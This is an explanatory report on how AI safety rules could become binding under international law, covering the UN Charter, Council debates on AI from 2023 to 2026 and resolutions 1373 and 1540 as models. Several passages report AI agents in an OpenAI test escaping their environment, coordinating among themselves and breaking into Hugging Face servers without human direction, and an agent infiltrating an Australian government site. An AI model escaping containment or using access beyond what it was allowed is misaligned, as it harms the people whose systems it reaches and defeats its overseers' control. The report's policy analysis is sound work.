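# How AI safety rules could become binding through the UN Security Council and other international bodies

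## What makes an international decision binding, and on whom?

AI safety rules are requirements on how companies and governments build, test, secure and release advanced AI systems. Some countries have such rules in their own laws. At the international level, almost all commitments so far are voluntary, meaning that they are public promises by a company or a government that create no obligation under international law. A binding decision is an act of an international body, or a provision of a treaty, that states have a legal duty to carry out. Only a few procedures can produce one, and the most powerful is that of the United Nations Security Council, which is responsible for international peace and security and has held meetings on AI since 2023.

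AI safety came before the UN Security Council because of two dangers. One is misuse, especially the possibility that a small group could use an AI model to make a biological weapon. The other is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and its operators cannot reliably stop it. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who chairs an international scientific report on AI safety, described both to the Council in September 2025, according to the UN transcript *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). He argued that governments should plan for loss of control even if it is unlikely. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, named the same two dangers to the Council on 23 September 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. He asked for an international system for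 reporting serious safety incidents, among other remedies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

In July 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing the hacking skill of AI agents, which are programs that pursue a task over many steps by themselves. The agents got out of their closed test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, outside investigators identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages on an improvised board, and some 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack peaked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the episode as a "warning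 shot" and reports that no human directed the agents' actions.

According to OpenAI, the agents obtained only limited private data from Hugging Face. But software that can leave a test environment can also reach systems in other countries. On the day of the Council's September 2026 meeting, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated an Australian government website in June, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The Council is poorly suited to incidents like these because it was built to deal with identifiable actors whose conduct others can attribute to them. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* treats this mismatch as the root of the Council's difficulty with AI.

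### The Security Council's powers

The Council's authority comes from the United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that every UN member has accepted. In Article 24, members give the Council primary responsibility for peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. In Article 25, they agree to "accept and carry out" its decisions. Unlike nearly every other international body, the Council can therefore bind states to future decisions because they consented in advance when they joined the UN.

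Fifteen states sit on the Council. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members. The General Assembly, in which every UN member has a seat, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Article 27, a procedural matter, such as whether to put an item on the agenda, needs nine votes from any members. Everything else needs nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", so any permanent member can veto a draft by voting against it, however large the majority. By long practice, an abstention does not count as a veto. The elected members also have some power, since the five permanent members need four more votes to reach nine, and any seven members can stop a text by withholding their votes.

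Article 27 of the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI. This duty does not apply to votes under Chapter VII, which lets the Council impose sanctions and other measures on states. A permanent member may therefore veto coercive measures aimed at itself or at companies on its soil. This matters for AI because the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, are both permanent members.

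Chapter VII opens with Article 39, under which the Council determines whether a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression" exists. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so the members make a political judgement. The NYU Center on International Cooperation considers the analysis of how AI bears on that judgement still underdeveloped. For instance, it is an open question whether a model able to help design a pathogen would qualify as a threat before anybody had used it that way.

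Once the Council has made the finding, Article 41 allows it to decide on measures short of armed force. The article lists examples, such as cutting off trade, transport and communications or breaking diplomatic relations, but the Council can choose others. Article 42 also allows military action. Article 2(7) of the United Nations Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, which would ordinarily seem to include licensing or inspecting a software company. However, the same paragraph exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII. Under Article 103, members' obligations under the Charter prevail over their obligations under any other international agreement. If the Council ordered all states to stop selling AI chips to a particular country, a state could not use a trade treaty to justify continuing to sell them.

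Article 26 of the UN Charter also deals expressly with arms control, but it has come to little. It makes the Council responsible for drawing up plans for "a system for the regulation of armaments" and submitting them to the UN's members. The Council set up a commission on conventional arms in 1947, but the Soviet Union withdrew in 1950 and the Council dissolved it in 1952. Since then there has been little effort to revive the article, according to *The UN Security Council Handbook* (2019), a guide by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. When the Council imposed weapons-related duties on every state in 2004, through resolution 1540, it used Chapter VII instead.

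### "Decides" and "calls upon"

A resolution is a text on which the Council votes. Its preamble gives reasons, and numbered operative paragraphs follow. Whether an operative paragraph is binding depends largely on its main verb. If the Council "decides" that all states shall make AI developers report serious incidents, states have a legal duty to do so. If it "urges" or "encourages" them to do so, it is making a recommendation. "Calls upon" usually signals a request but occasionally an order. A single resolution often mixes these verbs, so some of its paragraphs may be binding, but it is rarely accurate to call the whole resolution binding.

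The leading guidance on whether a Security Council resolution is binding comes from a case about Namibia, then called South West Africa. South Africa governed the territory under a mandate from the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. The General Assembly ended the mandate in 1966, but South Africa stayed. In 1970 the Council adopted resolution 276. It declares South Africa's presence illegal and "calls upon" all states to refrain from dealings with South Africa that are inconsistent with that declaration. The Council then asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, what legal consequences followed for states.

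The Security Council can bind states without invoking Chapter VII, at least as the International Court of Justice reads the Charter. In the *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971* (1971), the judges found no support in the Charter for the objection that Article 25 covers only enforcement measures under Chapter VII. They reasoned that the article refers to the Council's decisions without restriction and is placed next to Article 24, outside Chapter VII. It would also be superfluous if it covered only enforcement measures, because Articles 48 and 49 already make those binding.

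The other objection was that the Council's wording urged states to act rather than requiring them to. The Court replied that whether a paragraph binds depends on the terms of the resolution, the discussions that led to it, the Charter provisions that the Council invoked, and any other circumstances that help to establish its legal effect. An earlier resolution on Namibia had recalled members' obligations under Article 25. Largely on that ground, the Court concluded that the paragraph beginning "calls upon" bound every UN member, including those that had voted against it and those with no seat on the Council. Articles 24 and 25 did not bind states outside the UN.

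An advisory opinion is not itself binding, and this test leaves much open to dispute. A government that dislikes a paragraph of a resolution can search the record for speeches that describe it as only a request. Drafters who want certainty therefore write that the Council is "acting under Chapter VII" and then use the verb "decides".

Much of what the Council issues takes the form of statements rather than resolutions. The Council's president, who changes every month, makes a presidential statement on behalf of the whole Council after all fifteen members accept the text without a vote. Presidential statements carry political weight but do not normally create legal duties, and press statements rank below them.

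Meetings also differ in whether they can produce a decision. At a formal meeting, members can adopt a resolution, though they may only hear speeches and adopt nothing. An Arria-formula meeting, which one or more members host outside the official programme, cannot produce a decision. Nor can an informal interactive dialogue, the format of the Council's session on AI of 2 September 2026. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) distinguishes between these types, listing a British-led meeting in July 2023 as the first formal meeting on AI and a session that Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised that December as an Arria-formula meeting.

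### Who can bring a matter to the Council

Article 35 allows any UN member to bring a dispute, or a situation that might lead to one, to the Council, even if that state is neither a Council member nor involved in the dispute. Matters most often reach the Council this way, according to Security Council Report, and Iran was the first to use the article, in March 1946. Rule 2 of the United Nations' *Provisional Rules of Procedure of the Security Council* requires the president to call a meeting whenever a Council member requests one. The General Assembly can also call the Council's attention to situations likely to endanger peace.

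Under Article 99 of the United Nations Charter, the Secretary-General, the UN's chief official, may himself raise "any matter which in his opinion may threaten" international peace and security. This wording is broader than that of Article 35 because it requires neither a dispute between states nor a government willing to complain about another. A Secretary-General could raise an AI system he considered dangerous even if no government wanted to name the country where it was running.

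Companies have none of these rights. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI could have placed the July attack on the Council's agenda. But the Council can invite others to speak. Rule 37 covers states that are not Council members, and rule 39 covers "members of the Secretariat or other persons" who can supply information or other assistance, according to the United Nations survey of the Council's practice. The phrase "other persons" is broad enough to include the President of the European Council, António Costa, who spoke under rule 39 in the 2025 debate on AI, according to the United Nations record of that meeting.

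In September 2026 the Council heard three company heads, whom Arab News names as Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be...* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Amodei and Altman urged governments to set safeguards through the Council. But invited guests have no vote, and a company that wants its proposal to become a resolution needs a government on the Council to take it up.

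### The General Assembly, treaties and custom

Every state has one vote in the General Assembly and none has a veto, which makes it a more natural forum than the Security Council for countries that are not great powers. But the Assembly can generally only recommend, and Article 11 of the Charter requires it to refer any question of peace and security that needs action to the Council. Its binding decisions mostly concern the UN's internal affairs. For example, it apportions the UN's expenses among the members, who must pay their share. It can also create bodies, and in August 2025 it set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on AI governance.

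In the Namibia case, the International Court of Justice said that the General Assembly generally has the power only to recommend, but accepted that it could make a determination with legal effect in a specific case, as it did when it found that South Africa's mandate had ended. The Assembly still had to turn to the Security Council to get South Africa out. An Assembly resolution on AI safety could therefore state principles, commission studies and open negotiations, but a government that ignored its recommendations would not break the law.

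A treaty binds the states that consent to it. Signing is usually not enough. Each state must also ratify the text through its own constitutional process, and the treaty enters into force once enough states have done so. The United Nations Charter, for example, required ratification by the five permanent members and a majority of the other signatories under Article 110. A state that stays out of a treaty has no obligations under it. This is a serious limitation for AI, since a country that hosts a major developer could decline to join, or a developer could move its work to a country that had declined. The advantage of a treaty is that states which have negotiated the text line by line and put it through their parliaments have agreed to its particular duties, whereas under Article 25 of the Charter they have agreed only to carry out the Security Council's decisions.

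Customary international law arises without a signed treaty, when states generally follow a practice and believe that the law requires it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. Both elements are necessary, so a practice that states follow out of convenience does not become custom, nor does a principle that they endorse but disregard. The NYU Center on International Cooperation argues that custom on AI is already forming, as phrases such as "meaningful human control" recur in Council debates, Assembly resolutions and reports of the Secretary-General. That seems optimistic for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Repetition in speeches is some evidence of what states believe, but states have little settled practice in supervising developers. The day before the Council's September 2026 meeting, President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that he "rejects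 any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, as The Indian Express quotes him. It is easier to accept the centre's more modest point that repetition makes some positions politically harder to defend and may supply wording for a later treaty.

Soft law is lawyers' term for declarations, codes of practice, technical standards and other texts that influence conduct without creating legal duties. Company promises have a similar effect. Amodei pledged to the Council that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each new system safe, Yeni Şafak reports. If Anthropic broke that promise, no state would have a claim under international law. Soft law suits a technology that changes every few months because it is quick to write and revise, and companies can take part directly. A parliament or treaty conference can later copy a soft text into a binding one.

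### Why the duty falls on states

With few exceptions, international law binds only states. Article 25 of the UN Charter obliges "the Members of the United Nations", and in the Namibia case the Security Council told states, not mining firms or banks, to refrain from dealings with South Africa. International rules would normally reach an AI developer through the law of the country where it operates, though there are some more direct ways to bind a company.

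Suppose the Council decided that all states must require developers to report, within three days, any escape of AI agents from a test environment. Every member, including the United States, China and France, would have to make sure its law contained this requirement, with penalties for breaking it, by acting through its own legislature or regulators. The decision itself would place no obligation on a developer such as OpenAI. Once a state had the rule in its law, a developer that failed to report an escape would be breaking national law and would answer to a national authority. If a government never enacted the rule, it would be violating international law, but its developers could lawfully stay silent.

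Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford, told the Council in 2025 that only a handful of companies in a few countries build the most advanced models, according to the United Nations transcript. A rule on frontier AI can therefore legally bind every state, but its effect depends far more on what those few governments enact and enforce than on how many states are bound.

### Five routes

A promise about AI safety could become a duty of this kind in five ways.

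1. The Security Council could adopt a legislative resolution, one that lays general and lasting duties on all states instead of responding to a single crisis.
2. Some states could reach a deal outside the UN, and the Council could then endorse it in a resolution, with or without making its terms binding.
3. The Council could take up standards that an industry body or a small club of states had already written, and ask or order all states to apply them.
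4. States could negotiate a treaty, either with detailed duties from the start or as a framework convention, which sets principles and institutions first and leaves the details to later protocols.
5. States could create an international agency with powers of its own, for example to set rules, to inspect, or to report a state's breach to the Security Council.

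## What has the Security Council done about AI so far?

As of 4 December 2026, the Security Council had discussed AI at length but, according to the public record of its meetings, had adopted no resolution or presidential statement specifically about AI. No Council decision therefore obliges a state to test AI models, report incidents or supervise developers.

The Council has mentioned technology in texts on other subjects. In 2021 it recognised technology as a potential "force multiplier" for UN peacekeeping, according to the 24 November edition of Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). On 11 September 2026, members were due to adopt a presidential statement on terrorism after reportedly tense talks, partly over new wording on technology, according to that day's edition of *Security Council LIVE* (2026). The statement would not set rules for the companies that build frontier AI.

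### The first meetings, 2023 and 2024

The United Kingdom convened the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, while it held the Council's presidency, and its foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired the meeting. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told members that they could not leave AI development "solely to private sector actors", according to the UN's official summary, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*. He mainly asked for reliable ways to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities, misuse and safety flaws, because there were no agreed standards for such tests. He compared the industry to people "building engines without understanding the science of combustion", according to the machine-made transcript in Digital Watch's *UNSC meeting*.

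António Guterres, the Secretary-General, welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI and named the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, as one possible model. He said AI would be harder to control than earlier strategic technologies because powerful models were already available to the public, software could cross borders almost without trace, and private companies led the field. Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, made a smaller proposal, asking the Council to consider creating a working group on AI for peace and security.

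The members disagreed about what to do next. Mozambique wanted an intergovernmental agreement to govern and monitor AI. The United Arab Emirates wanted common rules "before it is too late" but warned against making them too rigid. China argued that leading technology companies should make clear who was responsible for their systems and avoid developing risky ones. The United States promoted a political declaration on military AI, which states could endorse without taking on legal duties. According to Digital Watch, Russia doubted that the Council should be discussing AI yet and wanted specialists to examine the subject first.

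The practical results came from outside the Council. Guterres announced an advisory board on AI, and Cleverly confirmed that Britain would host a summit on AI safety that autumn.

The United States convened the next formal meeting on 19 December 2024, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired it. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li briefed the Council. James Kariuki, Britain's deputy ambassador, praised American leadership in AI governance, including the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, in his speech *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*.

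Guterres spoke mostly about war. He warned against letting AI select or engage targets by itself, repeated his call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and asked the Council to help prevent a destabilising militarisation of AI, according to UN Geneva's *Humanity’s fate can’t be left to algorithms, UN chief tells Security Council*. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts* reports that other speakers wanted a UN framework to keep governance from fragmenting, while Russia objected to Western-led rules.

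Both meetings mixed the military use of AI with the safety of general-purpose models, which are separate problems for anyone drafting a resolution. For example, a ban on weapons that choose their own targets would mainly restrict armed forces and would not stop a company from releasing an untested chatbot that could help somebody make a pathogen.

### The 2025 debate and the four-member statement

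On 24 September 2025, President Lee Jae Myung of the Republic of Korea chaired an open debate, where states without a seat on the Council can also speak. According to the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, Lee recalled that the UN's central concern at its founding was the new threat of nuclear weapons.

Yoshua Bengio told the Council that AI could surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. He added that scientists "still do not know how to design AIs that will not harm people" and asked for far more research on safe AI, with substantial government oversight. Yejin Choi was more concerned about who could take part. Mishra's *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council* reports that she urged governments to invest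 in smaller, more adaptable systems that more countries could afford to build, and pointed out that leading models perform poorly in many languages other than English.

Guterres set four priorities: human control over the use of force, coherent global regulation, protection of information from manipulation, and help for poorer countries to develop AI. Developing countries repeatedly said they feared being left behind, according to the Stimson Center. Elected Council members from those countries might therefore be reluctant to vote for a text that restricted AI without addressing access to it.

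The United States had by then changed its position. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected global governance of AI and said his government would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Blinken had presided over the Council's previous formal meeting on AI only nine months earlier.

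The closest thing to a Council text on AI is a joint statement that Slovenia issued with France, Denmark and Greece on 31 December 2025, the last day of Slovenia's two-year term. The four governments recognised AI's potential for peace and security and the dangers of using it irresponsibly. They affirmed that its use must comply with international law, and promised to "remain seized of the implications of AI" for the Council's mandate, meaning that they would keep those implications under consideration.

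The four governments spoke only for themselves, so their text is neither a presidential statement nor a resolution. They also took no position on how the world should govern AI. The Stimson Center considers this vagueness useful because it lets interested members follow the security effects of AI without first settling whether the Council has jurisdiction. It also attributes the careful wording to disagreement among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI. That explanation seems to weaken the argument that the vagueness is useful, because if four sympathetic governments avoided the question of jurisdiction even among themselves, they had little prospect of getting the other eleven Council members to answer it.

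### The company heads' briefing of September 2026

The Council returned to AI twice in September 2026. Its informal interactive dialogue on 2 September dealt with practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation.

The Council's meeting on 23 September was its first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France convened it during its presidency, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. France raised the subject because AI makes expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry more widely available, including to people who would misuse it. A European diplomat told Reuters beforehand that the key question was whether interacting algorithms could one day trigger a war,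 according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the most structured proposals, which Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) sets out in some detail:

- narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a prohibition on using AI to develop biological weapons
- evaluation and verification systems, with which states could assess what frontier models can do and check whether others were keeping their commitments
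- common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, together with a system for notifying others of AI incidents that matter to global security.

The prohibition would be the easiest of these to write, since hardly any government would defend using AI to make biological weapons. But it would do little by itself to stop a terrorist, who would ignore it. To have an effect, it would have to require states to make developers test their models and block dangerous uses, and those duties depend on the standards and evaluations in the rest of Amodei's list. Clark told the Council in 2023 that no such standards existed, and three years later his company was still asking for them. The published accounts of Amodei's speech do not record him asking for a binding Council decision.

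Sam Altman of OpenAI argued that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could align them with human intentions, monitor them and keep them safe. He too wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. He also asked for fast, accurate systems to report and classify incidents, and for secure channels for governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts to warn each other of vulnerabilities. He told members that the industry "must not accept too much technological risk just because the benefits are ..." (dpa-AFX, 2026).

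Clément Delangue spoke as the head of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked. He told the Council that it had been the first company to publicly disclose a cyberattack by an autonomous agent. He suggested making companies share full agent traces, which are records of the steps an agent took. He said the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", in which attackers could gain an advantage over defenders, a handful of companies over everyone else, and a handful of countries over the rest. He recommended open-source AI to spread capability and control more widely. He also objected to fear-based accounts of AI and to language that makes the software sound human.

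Altman and Delangue both wanted more information about incidents to be shared, but they differed on how openly. A secure channel keeps the details of a vulnerability away from attackers. Sharing full traces more widely would let independent researchers learn from an attack, but it could also show someone how to repeat it. A Council resolution on incident reporting would have to specify who receives the reports and how much of them becomes public.

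Bengio challenged a common reason AI companies give for continuing to build dangerous systems, which is that a company that slows down alone will lose its place to a less careful rival. "The race is not a law of nature," he told the Council, according to Yeni Şafak, and he described it as a product of the companies' own choices. Amodei had taken a middle position, promising that Anthropic would slow down when safety required it but insisting that managing the risks was "bigger than any one company". If Bengio is right, companies cannot use the race as an excuse for inaction before rules exist. His argument does not show that restraint by one company would be enough, and he also urged governments to set up binding international frameworks.

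He also asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism. The definition could be the harder part. If an AI agent left its test environment and reached another company's server, but engineers stopped it before it did any damage, some governments would call that a serious incident and others a contained test failure. Without an agreed definition, a state could claim to meet a duty to report while reporting almost nothing.

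### What the governments answered

Kratsios told the Council that AI's rapid advance was "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it through new global structures, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He added that even international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance". He instead offered cooperation on best practices among governments that had each built up their own expertise and institutions, Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports.

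China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. He wanted large technology companies to "subject themselves to regulation by law and oversight by the public". Much of his speech was about competition with the United States, though he did not name it. He accused "certain major Powers" of trying to preserve their technological lead through monopoly, and warned that rival blocs would produce incompatible technical standards. Fu also promoted open-source AI and invited other countries to join China's initiative on AI governance.

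Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, argued that governments "cannot outsource to private companies the first duty of government", which is to protect people. He asked for rigorous testing of frontier models, enough access for governments to understand what AI companies are doing, and stronger defences for when testing fails. He noted that the leading companies had already offered such access and said governments should accept it. He also supported a single set of global principles and standards, according to FCDO's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He named the G20, a group of large economies that Britain was to chair in 2027, as the forum for advancing this work.

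Barrot came closest to asking for international rules through the UN. According to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), he urged states to write rules together within the UN framework, strengthen safeguards and oversight, and set up a mechanism for governing AI worldwide. Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Lepkin, also considered human control over AI essential, but he wanted each state to decide on its own controls. He thought any international dialogue should be among governments and proceed by consensus.

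Four of the five permanent members therefore accepted that AI needs some public control, and the fifth, the United States, accepted that governments should develop expertise. They disagreed over who should set the rules. In the published accounts of the meeting, none of the five proposed a draft resolution.

### Latvia's debate and the expert group

Latvia held the Council's presidency for the first time in November 2026 and chose technology as its main theme. On 24 November, Latvia's president, Edgars Rinkēvičs, chaired an open debate on resolving conflicts at a time of rapid technological change. The speakers included the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, a vice-president of Microsoft and representatives of 85 states, according to Huế ngày nay's *Việt Nam kêu gọi phát huy vai trò của công nghệ* (2026).

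Rinkēvičs argued that developers must test AI models before public release, and that independent evaluation and sharing information about incidents were also important, according to Mixnews' *Быть на шаг впереди рисков* (2026). The company heads had requested similar measures in September, but now the head of state presiding over the Council was calling for them. Guterres called for common baselines for frontier AI and for holding its makers to account, as governments do in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

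But most of the debate was about conflict. India's ambassador expressed grave concern that terrorists and other non-state actors might misuse AI, according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026). VietnamPlus' *Vietnam ready to join UN member states in responsible use* (2026) reports that speakers wanted AI used under human oversight and in line with international law, and saw benefits for early warning, mediation and peacekeeping. Its summary of the debate mentions no adopted text.

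Latvia's ambassador, Sanita Pavļuta-Deslandes, told reporters at the start of the country's Council presidency that the Council did not intend to establish global regulatory frameworks for AI and that this task remained with the General Assembly, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*. Her remark does not limit the Council's legal powers, and a later presidency could take another view. But if the Assembly alone worked on AI rules, those rules would be voluntary unless states also negotiated a treaty.

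The most lasting result of Latvia's presidency may be an informal expert group on technology, peace and security, which Latvia created with Greece and which first met on 18 November. The group resembles a looser version of what Yi Zeng proposed in 2023. Members can use it to hear regularly from specialists, but because it is informal, it cannot adopt decisions on the Council's behalf.

### Five gaps in the Council's machinery

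The NYU Center on International Cooperation published its diagnosis in September 2026, before the expert group first met. It identifies five practical gaps between what the Council knows about AI and what it does:

1. The Council has no structured access to technical expertise on AI risks.
2. Members do not consistently consider AI when they discuss particular countries.
3. Existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible for AI-enabled harm.
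4. The Council has not worked out how AI bears on a finding of a threat to the peace under Article 39.
5. The Council has fallen behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as prevention, mediation, peace operations and the monitoring of sanctions.

The July attack on Hugging Face shows how hard it can be to work out who is responsible for an attack. Even OpenAI was slow to discover that its own agents were behind it, and the Council has no investigators who could have examined OpenAI's systems. If the attack had hit a power grid during a crisis between two states, Council members might have had to discuss it for days without knowing whether it was caused by a government, a criminal group or a failed company test.

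The center advises the Council to adapt its existing tools, because the permanent members lack the consensus needed to create a new subsidiary body or agenda item. It recommends regular briefings on AI and attention to AI in reports on particular countries. The experts who already monitor violations for the Council could also look for violations that involve technology. The center also recommends clarifying how AI relates to Article 39 and using AI more in prevention and peace operations, with safeguards. It expects this use of AI to meet the least resistance, but expects much more resistance to limits on military AI, because permanent members are developing such systems.

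This is sound advice for helping the Council understand AI, and the new expert group fits it well, since Latvia and Greece could set it up informally. The advice offers less to anyone who wants binding safety rules, because even a well-briefed Council would need nine votes and no veto to require anything of states that host developers. Clarifying Article 39 is the center's only recommendation that bears directly on that power, and it is also the one most likely to provoke an argument about whether the Council should use it.

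### Can repeated debate create law?

The center's claim that the Council's debates are helping to form customary international law is worth examining, because custom could bind states without a Council vote. A customary rule might, for example, require every state to make developers test frontier models before release.

Such a rule would first need state practice. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969, the International Court of Justice looked for practice that was extensive and virtually uniform, including among the states whose interests were specially affected. For frontier AI, those states would surely include the United States and China. Governments would have to require the tests in their own law and act against developers that skipped them. Official speeches can also count as practice, but speeches in favour of testing carry little weight if the same governments let companies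 release untested models. Amodei's and Altman's statements to the Council do not count as state practice, because neither man speaks for a state.

Governments would also have to believe that international law already required the tests. The Council's debates contain very little evidence of this. Rinkēvičs recommended that governments and companies test before release, but calling for a new rule tends to suggest that the rule does not yet exist. Better evidence would be one government accusing another of breaking international law by failing to supervise a developer. Australia might have made such an accusation in September 2026, when, according to the Center on International Cooperation, its prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. The published accounts do not show him accusing the United States of breaking international law.

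Repeated resolutions have failed to create customary international law before. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice considered a long series of General Assembly resolutions condemning their use, several of which had passed with many negative votes and abstentions. The Court accepted the resolutions as a sign of deep concern but found that they did not establish a shared belief among states that using the weapons was illegal, which a customary ban would require. The Security Council's AI debates are even weaker evidence of a shared legal belief, because the Council has not voted on a common text.

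Open objection by a leading AI state can affect customary international law in two ways. Under the persistent objector rule, a state that clearly opposes a rule while it is forming, and keeps opposing it, is generally not bound by it. If the objector is one of the states most affected, its opposition is also evidence that the practice is not general enough for a rule to form. The United States objected before the Council in September 2025 and again in September 2026.

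Kratsios rejected global governance and centralised control, but in the published accounts he did not defend a right to let AI help terrorists make biological weapons. The American position therefore leaves some room for a narrow prohibition like the one Amodei proposed to become customary international law, and almost none for an international duty to submit frontier models to outside inspection. Even without American opposition, customary law could not supply the inspectors, because states would have to create and pay for an institution to employ them.

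## Could the Council order every state to regulate AI developers?

The Security Council has several times ordered every state to change its national law. The two most important examples are resolution 1373 of 2001, meant to cut off money for terrorists, and resolution 1540 of 2004, meant to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and traffickers. Both are legislative resolutions, meaning they impose general and lasting duties on all states. The Council could use the same procedure to make every state regulate AI developers. It would first have to find that there is a threat to the peace, and then write duties that very different governments could carry out.

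### Resolution 1373 and terrorist finance

The Council adopted resolution 1373 seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The meeting on the night of 28 September lasted three minutes and the vote was unanimous, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001).

In the preamble, the Council treated any act of international terrorism as a threat to international peace and security. This finding covered a whole category of conduct in any country, with no end date. Acting under Chapter VII, the Council decided that all states shall criminalize fundraising for terrorist acts, freeze the assets of people who commit them, and deny those people safe haven. It also required states to control their borders and help each other with criminal investigations.

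Some of this came from the 1999 International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism, which contains a similar offence of collecting money for terrorism but had not yet entered into force. The Council only called upon states to join the convention, yet it made a version of the offence binding on all of them, including those that had never signed.

Another paragraph of the resolution requires states to take steps to prevent terrorist acts, including by giving other states early warning. A resolution on AI could similarly require states to warn each other about AI incidents. For example, if AI agents escaped from a company's test environment, the government of the company's country would have to warn other states whose networks the agents might reach.

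The Council also set up a committee of all its members to monitor what states did, and called upon every state to report to the committee within 90 days.

### Resolution 1540 and weapons of mass destruction

Resolution 1540 followed the exposure of a nuclear black market. RFE/RL reported that by April 2004 Pakistan had admitted that A. Q. Khan, known as the father of its nuclear weapons programme, was involved in a network that sold nuclear parts to North Korea and Libya. The main weapons treaties were written chiefly to restrain governments, and supporters of the resolution argued that they did too little about private traffickers and terrorists.

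President George W. Bush asked the Council for a resolution in September 2003. Pakistan, then an elected member, complained that the five permanent members had negotiated the draft among themselves for five months. Datan (2005) writes in *Security Council Resolution 1540* that during those talks the draft changed from a broad initiative against the spread of weapons into a narrower code of conduct that all five could accept. The sponsors then consulted the elected members and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, and the Council held an open debate on 22 April 2004.

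Many speakers supported the draft's aim but doubted its content, according to the United Nations' *Concerns over Draft’s Implications Balanced by Widespread Agreement with Intent*. The sponsors revised the draft three times. At Pakistan's request, they grouped the paragraphs beginning with "decides" so that governments could see which ones were binding. They also made clear that the resolution was not retroactive and did not oblige any state to join a treaty. The Council adopted it on 28 April by fifteen votes to none, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004).

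The main duties are in the first three operative paragraphs of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* (2004):

- Paragraph 1 bars states from giving any form of support to non-state actors that try to obtain or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
- Paragraph 2 requires states to adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring or using such weapons, and from assisting or financing others who try.
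- Paragraph 3 requires states to control "related materials", which include equipment and technology. They must account for these items, protect them physically, police their borders and control exports, with penalties for violations.

Paragraph 3 requires a good deal of work from a country whose companies make fermenters, which can grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons. The government needs a law that lets officials refuse an export, a licensing office that can assess the buyer, and customs officers who can recognize a fermenter. The Council left the details to each government. The American representative told the Council that each state would need to review its own laws for gaps.

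A footnote defines a non-state actor as an individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. Whether someone qualifies therefore depends on what they are authorised to do, not on who employs them. An official at a state laboratory who privately sells bomb designs is a non-state actor in doing so, while a private company studying anthrax for a vaccine under a government licence is not.

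The resolution also set up a committee of all Council members, initially for up to two years. States were to send it a first report within six months on the steps they had taken or planned. The committee can ask questions and arrange help but cannot punish anyone. Britain assured other governments during the debate that any enforcement action would need a new Council decision.

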